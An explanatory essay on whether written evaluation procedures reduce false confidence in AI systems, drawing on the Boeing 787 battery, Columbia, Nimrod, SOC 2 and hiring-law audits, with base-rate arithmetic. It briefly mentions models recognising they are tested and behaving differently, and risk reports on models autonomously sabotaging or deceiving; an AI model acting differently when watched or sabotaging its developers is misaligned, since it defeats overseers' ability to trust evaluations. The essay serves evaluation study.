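# Whether codified evaluation procedures reduce false confidence in AI systems, and how to show it

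## What false confidence is and what a codified procedure is meant to do about it

Companies, governments and outside specialists test AI systems to find out what the systems can do and whether they are safe to use. People who did not run the tests, such as buyers, regulators and company boards, use the results to help decide whether to rely on a system. False confidence means believing a claim about a system more strongly than the evidence warrants. One proposed remedy is a codified procedure, which is a written set of steps for evaluating a system, specific enough that someone else can follow them and check that the evaluators did. Whether this reduces false confidence is an open question, since a written procedure can also become a formality that reassures people without revealing problems.

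Older engineering fields have had this problem longer than AI, and their investigators have documented it in more detail. The Boeing 787 battery is a good first case because its assessment went wrong in nearly every way an assessment can.

### The Boeing 787 battery

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) presents four case studies of safety work that reassured people without informing them. One covers the failure of lithium-ion batteries on two Boeing 787s in January 2013, nine days apart, the first on a parked aircraft in Boston and the second in flight over Japan. In each battery, a short circuit in one cell set off thermal runaway, a self-reinforcing rise in temperature, which spread to the neighbouring cells. Four passengers had minor injuries.

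The makers had considered this failure. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, which built the battery, drove a steel nail through one cell of a fully charged prototype to cause a short circuit. The cell vented smoke, and its neighbours warmed up but did not vent. GS Yuasa, Boeing and Thales, the contractor for the power system, concluded from this one documented test that runaway in one cell would not spread to others. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, later listed what the test had left out. GS Yuasa had run it at 10 to 15°C, about the temperature of the equipment bay in flight, although the battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C. The prototype also differed from the final design and lacked the wire that grounds the battery case on the aircraft.

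Correcting either of those omissions, the heat or the wiring, was enough to reverse the 2006 result, at least in the single trial of each. When the NTSB and a testing laboratory repeated the nail test at 70°C, still without the ground wire, the runaway spread to every cell. The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014) describes no runaway of the whole battery without the ground wire, but one when the battery was wired as on the aircraft. The Japanese investigators saw the runaway spread in the aircraft configuration even at 30°C. A test's validity is whether it measures the property its users take it to measure. The 2006 test had poor validity because it measured how a cool, ungrounded prototype behaves.

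GS Yuasa also scanned finished cells for manufacturing defects and rejected fewer than 1% of them. The NTSB found that the scanner's resolution was too coarse to show individual layers of the cell windings, so it could miss small wrinkles and stray particles. GS Yuasa did not know this. The fire in Boston destroyed the evidence of what started the short circuit, so nobody can say that a missed defect caused it. A rejection rate under 1% is consistent both with few defects and with an inspection that cannot detect them. The NTSB favoured the second explanation only after its investigators had visited the factory and taken cells apart.

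The estimate of how often a cell would vent had a related weakness. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 industrial cells of similar design in service, and none had failed. This is a clean result, meaning a test, or here a service record, in which nobody observed a failure. GS Yuasa converted it into a failure rate by a method that the NTSB considered consistent with industry practice, and Boeing put the rate at about one venting per 10 million flight hours. What the NTSB could not find was any documented comparison between the working conditions of an industrial cell and those of an aircraft battery. The fleet had flown 51,662 hours by the time of the second failure. That is one event per 26,000 hours or so, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Had the prediction been right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 75,000. (Rae and Alexander give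 the prediction as one in ten billion hours. Both official investigations have ten million, which is bad enough.)

Boeing's authorised representatives and engineers from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, reviewed the safety assessment independently, and none of them caught the problem. Boeing's certification documents cited a draft FAA circular which asked applicants to identify and justify the assumptions behind a safety analysis, but Boeing's analysis did not identify the assumption that runaway would not spread. The 787 case suggests that adding written guidance is not enough on its own, because neither the company nor the regulator noticed that the analysis fell short of the guidance they already had.

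### Improving safety, assessing it and assuring others of it

Rae and Alexander sort safety work by what it accomplishes. "Ensurance" makes the system safer, as Boeing's later redesign did by adding insulation between the cells and a steel enclosure around the battery. Assessment improves what people know about safety. Assurance shows other people, who often took no part in the other work, that a system meets a claim. One activity can serve several of these purposes. The nail test, for example, taught the engineers something about the battery, and its result then went into the safety assessment that supported certification.

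Regulators typically assume that an activity which demonstrates safety would also have revealed any danger. Rae and Alexander call the failure of this assumption "probative blindness". They define a probatively blind activity as one that gives stakeholders "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides about real problems". To identify instances, they look for a specific activity that someone carried out, an intention or belief that it would yield new information about safety, and no change in the organisation's beliefs afterwards. The definition doesn't require those beliefs to be false, because people can usually judge that only in hindsight.

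The condition about unchanged belief is odd when taken alone, because a good test of a sound system will often leave a well-informed organisation believing what it believed before, without any blindness. The condition works in their study because they counted only activities that bore on a cause of the accident, so there was always something to find. For a system that has not failed yet, a better question is whether the result would have been different if the system had the fault. A result has probative value to the extent that it should change belief because it would probably have been different had the claim been false. GS Yuasa's scans had very little probative value for small defects, since a wrinkled winding and a smooth one would probably have looked alike on the screen.

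Four accidents cannot show how common such safety activities are. Rae and Alexander chose disasters because they are well documented, and they present their account of the causes as cautious hypotheses. They propose studying ordinary operation next to find out how often a safety activity significantly changes a design or how people operate it.

### False confidence, codified procedures and compliance

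Probative blindness, a property of activities, often accompanies false confidence, a property of beliefs, but an uninformative test can also leave people with a belief that happens to be right. False confidence is hard to measure for a single system, because the system either has the fault or lacks it. Across many systems, it can be measured as the gap between how often people expect a claim to hold and how often it does. People are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, and an experimenter can score this. An auditor who fabricates a report creates false confidence, but it can also arise without anyone lying.

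A codified procedure is meant to narrow the gap by settling the important choices before anyone sees a result. For the nail test, it would have stated the claim (runaway in one cell does not spread), the conditions (maximum operating temperature, final design, aircraft wiring), the number of repetitions and the result that counts as a failure. GS Yuasa could still have cut corners, but Boeing or the FAA could then have compared what it did with what the procedure required. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) likewise recommends that AI evaluators define the range of acceptable results, or the threshold for concern, before they run a test. A procedure can also call for a seeded fault, which is a fault put into a system on purpose to score evaluators on whether they find it. GS Yuasa could easily have exposed its scanner's resolution problem by scanning a few cells with known wrinkles.

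Evaluation awareness, an AI model's recognition that it is being tested, may change how the model behaves. Battery tests do not have this difficulty, because a nail test repeated under the same conditions involves the same physics.

Codifying a test also locks in its omissions. After the 787 incidents, the FAA worked with RTCA, an organisation that develops aviation standards, to add a test in which a single cell goes into thermal runaway. The NTSB welcomed this but noted that the standard covers the battery by itself and so might not address how it is installed in the aircraft. The ground wire is part of the installation, so the new test could have left out one of the conditions that had made the old one misleading, this time with the authority of a standard. People who assess AI professionally are similarly divided over standards. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025) reports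 interviews with 15 professionals and experts in the field. Some wanted standards for consistency and clarity, while others thought that in practice standards often limit both the process and its results.

What a procedure checks matters as much as how precisely it is specified. A compliance-style assessment can be perfectly codified, but it checks whether required documents, policies or activities exist and does not examine how the system behaves. Groves and colleagues distinguish a technical audit, which measures a system's inputs and outputs for things like accuracy or bias, from a compliance audit, which establishes whether an organisation has completed certain processes. Before the 787 incidents, Boeing used a certification company to help ensure that its suppliers had an accredited quality management system. Thales audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 discrepancies. All were closed,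 but none directly concerned the manufacture of the cells.

Such checks are useful because they cost little and because a company with no testing policy is probably not doing much testing. They become misleading when readers treat a certificate about an organisation as evidence about a product. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications and information agency NTIA, records public commenters' warnings that audits can decay into rote checklist compliance and "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. The agency still favoured audits, with replicable, standardised methods for the broader ones.

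### Assessment of AI systems in late 2026

Much of the public evidence about the most capable models comes from their developers, sometimes with an outside review attached. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR, an independent evaluation group. A report like this resembles an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. When the claim is about safety, the argument is usually called a safety case. METR (2026) later reviewed the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the risks of automating research and development. METR's *Frontier Risk Report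 (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot assessment of the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These exercises differ considerably in depth, and the terms for them can obscure the differences because, as Bogen observes, people often use "auditing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance to distinguish them. The lowest is an audit that typically takes a few weeks and relies mainly on access to the model through its programming interface, and the highest is continuous verification that aims to detect active deception.

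Other assessments focus mainly on the organisation. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems, but the certificate covers how the company manages its AI work, not how any given model behaves. Law creates part of the demand for assessment. Groves and colleagues point to New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and to the European Union's AI Act, whose requirements include a risk management system for providers of high-risk systems. In the United States the newest commitments are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the September agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines. By 31 December 2026 SpaceX, Google,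 Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when each company also aims to have held a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could meet all of these deadlines before anyone outside it had tested a model.

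### An example with 100 systems

Suppose developers submit 100 AI systems for assessment, and 20 of them have a serious fault. A weak assessment passes 90% of the faulty systems and 95% of the sound ones. A stricter assessment passes 20% of the faulty systems and 90% of the sound ones. Buyers see only the verdict and expect 2% of the systems that pass to be faulty.

| | Weak assessment | Stricter assessment |
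| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty systems that pass, of 20 | 18 | 4 |
| Sound systems that pass, of 80 | 76 | 72 |
| All systems that pass | 94 | 76 |
| Faulty share of the systems that pass | 19% | 5% |
| Faulty share that buyers expect | 2% | 2% |
| False confidence | 17 points | 3 points |

Each faulty system that passes is a false pass, a favourable verdict on a system with the fault that the assessment was meant to find. Sensitivity is the share of faulty systems, or of faults, that a procedure detects: 10% for the weak assessment and 80% for the stricter one. Specificity is the share of sound systems that a procedure correctly passes, here 95% and 90%. If *p* is the share of faulty systems among those that developers submit, the share among those that pass is

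*p*(1 − sensitivity) / [*p*(1 − sensitivity) + (1 − *p*) × specificity].

Before any assessment, a buyer who picked a system at random had a 20% chance of getting a faulty one. A pass from the weak assessment lowers that chance to 19%, so it is almost no evidence that a system is sound, even though the assessment did find two faulty systems and that fact could truthfully be advertised. A pass from the stricter assessment lowers the chance to 5%.

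The result also depends on how common faults are, which is what assessors of AI systems are least likely to know. If only 2 systems in 100 were faulty, about 1.9% of those passing the weak assessment would be faulty, so the buyers' expectation of 2% would be almost exactly right even though the assessment was close to worthless. Accurate expectations therefore do not prove that a test works.

It also follows that false confidence can fall without better testing. The weak assessor in the original example could publish the 19% figure, or replace "safe" with "passed these tests under these conditions". If the buyers believed this and adjusted, their false confidence would drop from 17 points to zero. They would benefit, since they could keep a backup or decline to buy. But 18 faulty systems would still be on the market, and no buyer could tell which they were. Anyone who credits a procedure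 with reducing false confidence should also say how many faults it found, because a disclaimer can produce the same reduction.

In this example, the stricter assessment stops 14 more faulty systems than the weak one, but it also rejects 8 sound systems instead of 4. Leaving aside the cost of testing, it is worth using whenever releasing a faulty system does more than about 0.3 times the harm of rejecting a sound one. Most serious faults easily exceed that threshold, but it rises as faults get rarer. With 2 faulty systems in 100, the stricter assessment would reject about 5 more sound systems than the weak one and stop 1.4 more faulty ones, so a faulty release would have to do at least 3.5 times the harm of a wrongful rejection.

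## How assessments come to reassure without testing

The weak assessment in the example with 100 systems reassured buyers because its test missed most of the faults. The 2006 nail test on the Boeing 787 battery failed in much the same way. Other assessments reassure people without testing the system, or start with a reasonable test whose result changes before it reaches the people who rely on it. Cases from home insulation, security auditing, hiring software, spaceflight and web commerce show how this happens. In most of them, an outsider could have noticed the problem by asking for one more piece of information.

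### Checking the paperwork in place of the system

In February 2009 the Australian government offered to pay for ceiling insulation in private homes, partly to create jobs quickly during the financial crisis. Installers fitted it in more than a million homes before the government ended the programme a year later. Four young installers died, three by electrocution and one of heat stroke. The programme's early audits relied heavily on desk checks, which could confirm that an installer was registered and had claimed for a real address, but only someone in the roof could find a metal staple driven through a live cable. The Australian National Audit Office, in *Home Insulation Program* (2010), counted nearly 14,000 roof inspections by March 2010, when the programme had already ended. Close to 30% of the inspections found some deficiency, from minor quality problems to serious safety concerns.

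A file can also describe checks that never took place. That is the allegation against Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies obtain security reports. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which a certified public accountant gives an opinion on a company's controls over customer data. In the more demanding Type II version, the auditor tests whether the controls worked over a period of months and lists each test with its result. In March 2026 an anonymous former client accused the company, in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), of writing those results itself and having audit firms sign them without real verification.

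The accusation rests largely on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to clients' reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports in the leak and found the same sentence about an endpoint security product in 493 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reports could still differ elsewhere, and companies with the same controls could reasonably describe them in the same words. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve made roughly this defence on 20 March, replying that its templates were "starting points only" and that overlap was to be expected when clients adopt a fixed set of controls.

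Shared test results are much harder to explain that way. According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports had the same test procedures and conclusions. In every one, the auditor had supposedly been unable to test certain controls because there had been no security incident, no significant change in key roles and no departing customer to trigger them. This is just about believable for security incidents. If each company had a 1% chance of one during the audit period, there would be a 7% chance that none of the 259 had any. But if each had even a 10% chance of losing a customer, and these chances were independent, the chance that none did would be below one in 100 billion. All 259 reports also included a control that the company held cybersecurity insurance. The auditor supposedly could not test this because there had been no cyber incidents, which has no bearing on whether an insurance policy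 exists.

Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in a description of its own business. If accurate, that is probably the most damaging detail, because no evidence about the client could have influenced the verdict.

Delve denies the allegations. Its chief executive told clients that their audit reports remained valid and described the leaked documents as drafts. If they were drafts, auditors may have changed them before signing. In The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), the founders call the posts a smear campaign built on fabricated claims and screenshots taken out of context. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

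Accountants had complained about template reports before DeepDelver published anything. In February 2026 an auditor quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* said that any five such reports would differ only in the client's logo. The AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, has since turned that comparison into a check. In a May 2026 alert, it told its peer reviewers, who inspect other firms' work, that looking at a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. Where the risk looks high, for example because an audit finished implausibly fast, reviewers should compare several engagements, often about five, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical, the reviewer will probably conclude that the work does not conform to professional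 standards. The AICPA has also warned its members about tool vendors. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* and AICPA's *Ethics Staff Insights* (2026) both discuss contracts that let a vendor set an auditor's fee or deadline, but none of the guidance cited here names Delve.

Comparing five reports is likely to expose a template only if the firm uses it often. If a firm used a template for half its clients, five reports picked at random would include at least two template reports about 81% of the time. If it did so for one client in ten, the chance would be about 8%. A buyer usually has just one report and can't make the comparison, but can still ask for the evidence behind that report. DeepDelver writes that quite a few large customers never opened the report and just ticked an internal box. Others asked for the penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into the system, that the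 company's policies described. The test had never taken place, and several deals collapsed during these reviews.

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover a company's practices, not its model's behaviour. A developer could deserve a clean SOC 2 report and still sell a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

### Letting the assessed party decide whether the rule applies

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year, post the results and notify candidates. The main measurement it requires is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75, just below the 0.8 that American regulators have long used as a rule of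 thumb for possible discrimination.

The law's weak point is that employers judge for themselves whether it covers their tools. Under the city's rules, it covers a tool only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other criterion. Usually only the employer knows how much weight the score gets. An employer that concludes the law doesn't cover its tool need not publish anything, including that conclusion.

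Wright, Muenster and colleagues measured the outcome in *Null Compliance* (2024). Their 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 posted audits and 13 of the required notices. An employer without a posted audit might be breaking the law, but it might also have decided that its tool was out of scope, or not use such a tool at all. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law. Nearly all the posted audits had impact ratios above 0.8. They suggest that employers' discretion over whether the law applies to them may explain this too. An employer with a poor ratio has an obvious reason to decide that it does not apply, because publishing the figure could invite a discrimination claim. The posted audits could therefore all be accurate and still give a badly skewed picture of the hiring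 tools in use.

Employers and auditors also have discretion within the audit itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which uses the law as its case study, notes that the rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The law also allows some historical data, such as particular periods, to be excluded if the choice is disclosed. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) analysed audits under the law while building a compliance tool. The difficulties they list in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* include the range of demographic groups covered and the reliability of the data.

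The city's own enforcement did little to fill the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, while the department had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the department's review had a sensitivity of about 6%, lower than that of the weak assessment in the earlier example. The true figure may be higher, since some of the 17 may not have been violations. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective", citing inaccurate compliance reviews and poor handling of complaints.

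The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It was therefore weakest where violations were most likely. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the department has since agreed to adopt most of the recommendations.

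The city government has a similar problem with its own software. City & State (2026) covers a later state audit, which found that the city relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. A city spokesman responded that the latest annual report documented a record number of them. That may well be progress, but nobody can judge it without an estimate of how many tools the agencies left out. Counts of published AI audits are similarly hard to interpret without an estimate of how many audits were required. A rule could reduce the problem with little extra work by making companies file a signed explanation if they decide it does not cover them. A company that neither published an audit nor filed an explanation would then be in violation, and an inspector could check the explanations.

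### Losing the doubt on the way up

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and struck the left wing. Engineers from NASA and its contractors spent the following week estimating the damage, partly with Crater, a model that predicts how deeply debris penetrates the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report* (2003) reproduces a slide on which the engineers put the volume of the foam at 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches in the model's calibration tests, which made the foam 640 times larger than anything in the calibration data.

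The engineers did disclose this. They put the comparison at the bottom of the slide and noted that the flight condition was well outside the test database. But the slide's title referred to the "conservatism" of the test data, and a manager skimming it would reasonably have felt reassured. On 24 January they briefed a manager, who summarised their work orally for the team running the mission and mentioned considerable uncertainty about the size of the debris and where it had hit. By the end of the exchange, the team's chair had restated the finding as no threat to the flight, with perhaps some extra repairs after landing. NASA never obtained the pictures of the wing that engineers had requested. Columbia broke up on re-entry on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at a panel from a shuttle wing, it made a hole about 16 inches across.

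Nobody in this chain had to lie for the caveats to be lost. Each person shortened what the last one had told them, and summaries usually keep the verdict but cut the conditions attached to it. If each of three successive summaries has a 70% chance of keeping a particular caveat, the caveat reaches the top only about a third of the time. Rae and Alexander argue that the beliefs that matter are often those of the people who receive a safety activity's output and decide what to do, rather than those of the people who carry it out. By that standard, the debris analysis was probatively blind even though the analysts knew its main limitation.

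The caveat was easier to drop because foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without disaster, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance matter. Rae and Alexander cite the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for this, the "normalisation of deviance", in which people stop seeing a recurring warning sign as important once they have absorbed it into routine operations.

A board member or regulator can check for this kind of loss by tracing one sentence of the executive summary back to the original analysis. For an AI system, the comparison should cover the model version, the languages tested, the tools the model could use and how hard the testers tried to make it fail. If the summary reads "no significant risk" and the technical report reads "no significant risk in English, without internet access", someone has dropped two conditions that may matter a great deal.

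### Attracting the applicants with the most to hide

In the 2000s a company called TRUSTe sold privacy seals that websites could display to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared sites with and without the seal, using ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. SiteAdvisor rated 5.4% of the certified sites as untrustworthy, against 2.5% of the others. The gap remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so the possibility that certified sites did more things that could go wrong does not fully explain it. A rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau, which was harder to get, did not show the same pattern.

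Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A well-known and reputable shop gains little from a seal, whereas a dubious one may gain a lot, and if the certifier verifies little, the dubious one will get it. The formula for the 100 systems can accommodate this. Let *k* be how many times likelier the owner of a faulty system is to apply for the certificate than the owner of a sound one. Then

odds of a fault after a pass = odds in the whole market × *k* × (1 − sensitivity) / specificity.

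Suppose that 20% of all systems on the market are faulty and *k* is 2. Among systems that pass the weak assessment, 32% will be faulty, so a buyer would do better to choose at random from the whole market. Among those that pass the stricter assessment, 10% will be faulty. A certificate becomes a bad sign once *k* exceeds specificity divided by (1 − sensitivity), which is about 1.06 for the weak assessment and 4.5 for the stricter one. The weak certificate is therefore a bad sign even if owners of faulty systems are only slightly more likely than other owners to seek assessment. A stricter test probably lowers *k* too, since owners who expect to fail have less reason to pay for an attempt.

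Edelman's percentages imply that the odds of being untrustworthy were about 2.2 times as high for certified sites as for uncertified ones. If TRUSTe's review rejected no untrustworthy sites, then untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as others to seek the seal. If it rejected half of them and passed nearly all the sound ones, they must have been about 4.5 times as likely to seek it. The data are consistent with both possibilities, and both count against the seal as a signal of trustworthiness.

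Edelman's figures may understate how accurate the TRUSTe seal was as a certification of privacy practices, since a site can fully honour its privacy policy while offering harmful downloads. This defends the seal only if visitors understood that it covered just privacy.

### Reading more into a label than the test covered

In a 2003 national survey, *Americans and Online Privacy*, Joseph Turow found that 57% of American adults who used the internet at home believed that a website with a privacy policy would not share their information with other companies. A privacy policy only states what a company does with data, and that may include selling it.

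Scharowski, Benk and colleagues tested how people react to AI certification labels in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). They interviewed 12 people and surveyed a census-representative sample of 302, who considered AI systems with and without a label in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The label significantly increased trust and willingness to use the system, more so when the stakes were high. Interviewees found labels more helpful for their worries about privacy and data protection than for worries about model performance, which suggests that at least some people distinguish between the things a label might cover.

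This is good evidence that labels affect people's beliefs, most strongly where a mistake would be most serious. It does not yet show false confidence, because the participants judged scenarios and there was no actual system whose quality could be compared with their trust. An experimenter would need to vary the assessment behind the label, telling some participants that assessors had read the company's policies and others that assessors had tried for weeks to make the system fail. If trust rose equally in both groups, participants would be responding to the label regardless of the assessment behind it.

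In *False Sense of Security*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman (2018) argues that every precaution people know about makes them feel safer, whether or not it works. Problems arise when people feel safer than a precaution makes them, or when they underrate one that works well. Sandman expects overrating to do the most harm when the hazard is serious and several imperfect precautions are available, because people who overrate one will neglect the others. AI safety fits that description closely. A company that trusts a certificate too much may decide that it can manage without monitoring, a human reviewer or a backup system.

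How often people who take one precaution neglect other precautions is less clear. Sandman notes that those who take one often take more. For example, people who buy burglar alarms are also more likely to lock their doors. But he also cites a 2017 study of healthcare workers who had a flu-like illness, in which 45% of those vaccinated against flu had gone to work sick, compared with 29% of the unvaccinated. The vaccinated workers may have assumed they couldn't have flu, or conscientious employees may be more likely both to get vaccinated and to work while sick. A survey like this can't show which explanation is right.

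### What compliance checks are good for

Sandman has also collected examples of people using "false sense of security" to argue against precautions they already disliked. In 2014 California repealed a law that made food workers wear gloves, on the ground that gloves encouraged carelessness. Critics of compliance-style assessment can do the same. Almost anything might lull someone, including a certificate, so these critics should show that people believe more than the check supports, and consider what would happen without it.

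Without such checks, many companies would probably skip the basics. A reviewer with a checklist can discover that a company has no process for reporting incidents, that nobody is responsible for a deployed model, or that staff laptops lack disk encryption. These faults are mundane, but common and easy to fix. The software that SOC 2 auditors worry about can even improve this work. The Journal of Accountancy article acknowledges that auditors can use it to pull evidence directly from a client's systems, instead of accepting dozens of screenshots as they once had to. Automatically checking whether encryption is switched on does test the system, though narrowly.

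Compliance checks that look for documents are much better for ruling companies out than for vouching for them, though they are mostly sold for vouching. Suppose that 95% of the companies that test their AI models seriously have a written testing policy, and so do 70% of those that don't. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a company tests seriously should drop to about 14% on learning that it has no policy, but rise only to about 58% on learning that it has one.

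Records also let people find out later what went wrong. DeepDelver could compare conclusions across 259 companies because SOC 2 auditors have to list every test and result. The Columbia investigators could trace the lost caveat because NASA had kept the slides and recorded the meetings. Signatures don't make a claim true, but they give the signer a personal reason to check it. A company's management signs a statement that its SOC 2 report is accurate, and an accountant signs the opinion and can face a state licensing board over it.

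*Delve into compliance theatre*, from the podcast Complex Systems, also describes regimes like SOC 2 as "intentionally viral", because a company that has gone through one tends to demand the same of its suppliers. This can spread decent security habits to thousands of firms that no regulator would ever visit, but it spreads empty reports just as efficiently, which is why the podcast distinguishes good compliance from the "Potemkin village" kind.

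What a reader may conclude depends on what the checker looked at.

| What the checker saw | What it supports | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A written policy for testing models before release | The company has committed itself, and others can hold it to the policy | Whether anyone follows the policy |
| Dated test records with raw results | Someone ran those tests on that version | Whether the tests would have found a serious fault |
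| A named executive who approves each release | Someone must answer for a bad decision | Whether that person hears about the doubts |
| A bias audit with impact ratios | The tool's selection rates in the data used | Other tools, other groups and later versions |

Admitting these limits may not put customers off, though certifiers may fear that it would. The little evidence Sandman has comes from his colleague Jody Lanard and a group of Southeast Asian officials, who tried two messages about bird flu on staff at a Malaysian hotel. Some heard enthusiastic praise of hand-washing, and others heard that it was not all that great but was the best precaution available. Those who heard the candid version planned to wash their hands more. These were informal focus groups about a hypothetical outbreak, so they prove very little, but a certifier could run the same comparison on a label that reads "we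 reviewed the company's documents and did not test the model".

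## Stating the claim and working out how much testing it needs

A certifier that did test the model would still need a more exact word than "safe" for the label, because hardly any test result contradicts it. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to offer customers an AI assistant that answers questions about medicines. If the assistant gives one bad answer in a thousand, some people will call it safe and others won't, and more testing cannot settle the matter. The following claim can fail:

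*When adult customers ask version 3 of the assistant, in English, about the dose of a common medicine, it recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1% of conversations, with 95% confidence.*

### Turning "safe" into a claim that can fail

The behaviour being tested is recommending a dangerous dose, so somebody, perhaps two pharmacists working from the same reference book, has to decide which doses are dangerous. Their rule affects the result because, as Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a failure rate depends on the model, how testers try to provoke failures, and how they score the responses. A stricter scorer will find a higher rate in the same model.

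The claim covers English-speaking adults asking version 3 about common medicines. If some customers write in Spanish, the chain has to test Spanish separately or not offer it. A narrower claim covers fewer uses, but it may be the only kind that testing can support. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that these practices do not support broad claims about how a system of AI agents will behave. They think narrower claims, such as claims about a bounded set of missions, are achievable if the methods mature.

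The failure rate needs a unit, such as a prompt, a response or a conversation. Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 harmful prompts, and for four of the prompts the model produced a response that they judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, with 95% confidence. Users would want to know the rate per response, which is slightly different, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640. The pharmacy chain should probably count conversations, since a customer may get the dangerous answer only on the fourth question.

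The limit should depend on the consequences of failure. If customers have 10,000 conversations a day about doses, a 1% failure rate means 100 dangerous recommendations a day, which is surely too many. Aviation regulators have long done this kind of calculation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a given critical system has about a 10% chance of failing catastrophically at least once over the 30-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, and each aircraft has many such systems. The 1% limit makes the arithmetic easy to explain, but the chain would need a much lower one.

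### The assurance case and its critics

Test results support a claim about customers only if something connects the two. In an assurance case, that connection is the argument. A careful developer also lists the doubts that would defeat the argument, called defeaters.

| Part of the case | Pharmacy assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | Dangerous doses in fewer than 1% of conversations, under the stated conditions |
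| Evidence | 299 test conversations without a dangerous dose |
| Argument | The test questions resemble customers' questions, the pharmacists scored the answers correctly, and the tested version is the one in use |
| Possible defeaters | Customers misspell drug names; some doses are dangerous only for people with kidney disease; the model recognised the test; the supplier has since updated the model |

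Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part of assurance for AI agents, because a company can have a claim and plenty of evidence, and so appear to have assurance, without anyone examining whether the evidence supports the claim. The Boeing 787 nail test had this problem. Anyone trying to explain in writing why its result applied to an installed battery would have had to think about the ground wire.

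The best-known failure of an assurance case is the British Ministry of Defence's safety case for the RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, 18 months after the case was completed, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan when leaking fuel met a hot pipe. The aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), severely criticised the safety case, and its leader restated the findings in a 2017 speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*. According to the speech (Haddon-Cave, 2017), the ministry outsourced the case entirely to the aircraft's manufacturers, and very few people at the base that flew the Nimrods knew it existed. The case left 40% of the risks open or badly mitigated, including the fatal one. *Normalisation of deviance*, in the London Review of Books, quotes the review's findings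 that the case cost more than £400,000 and that the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

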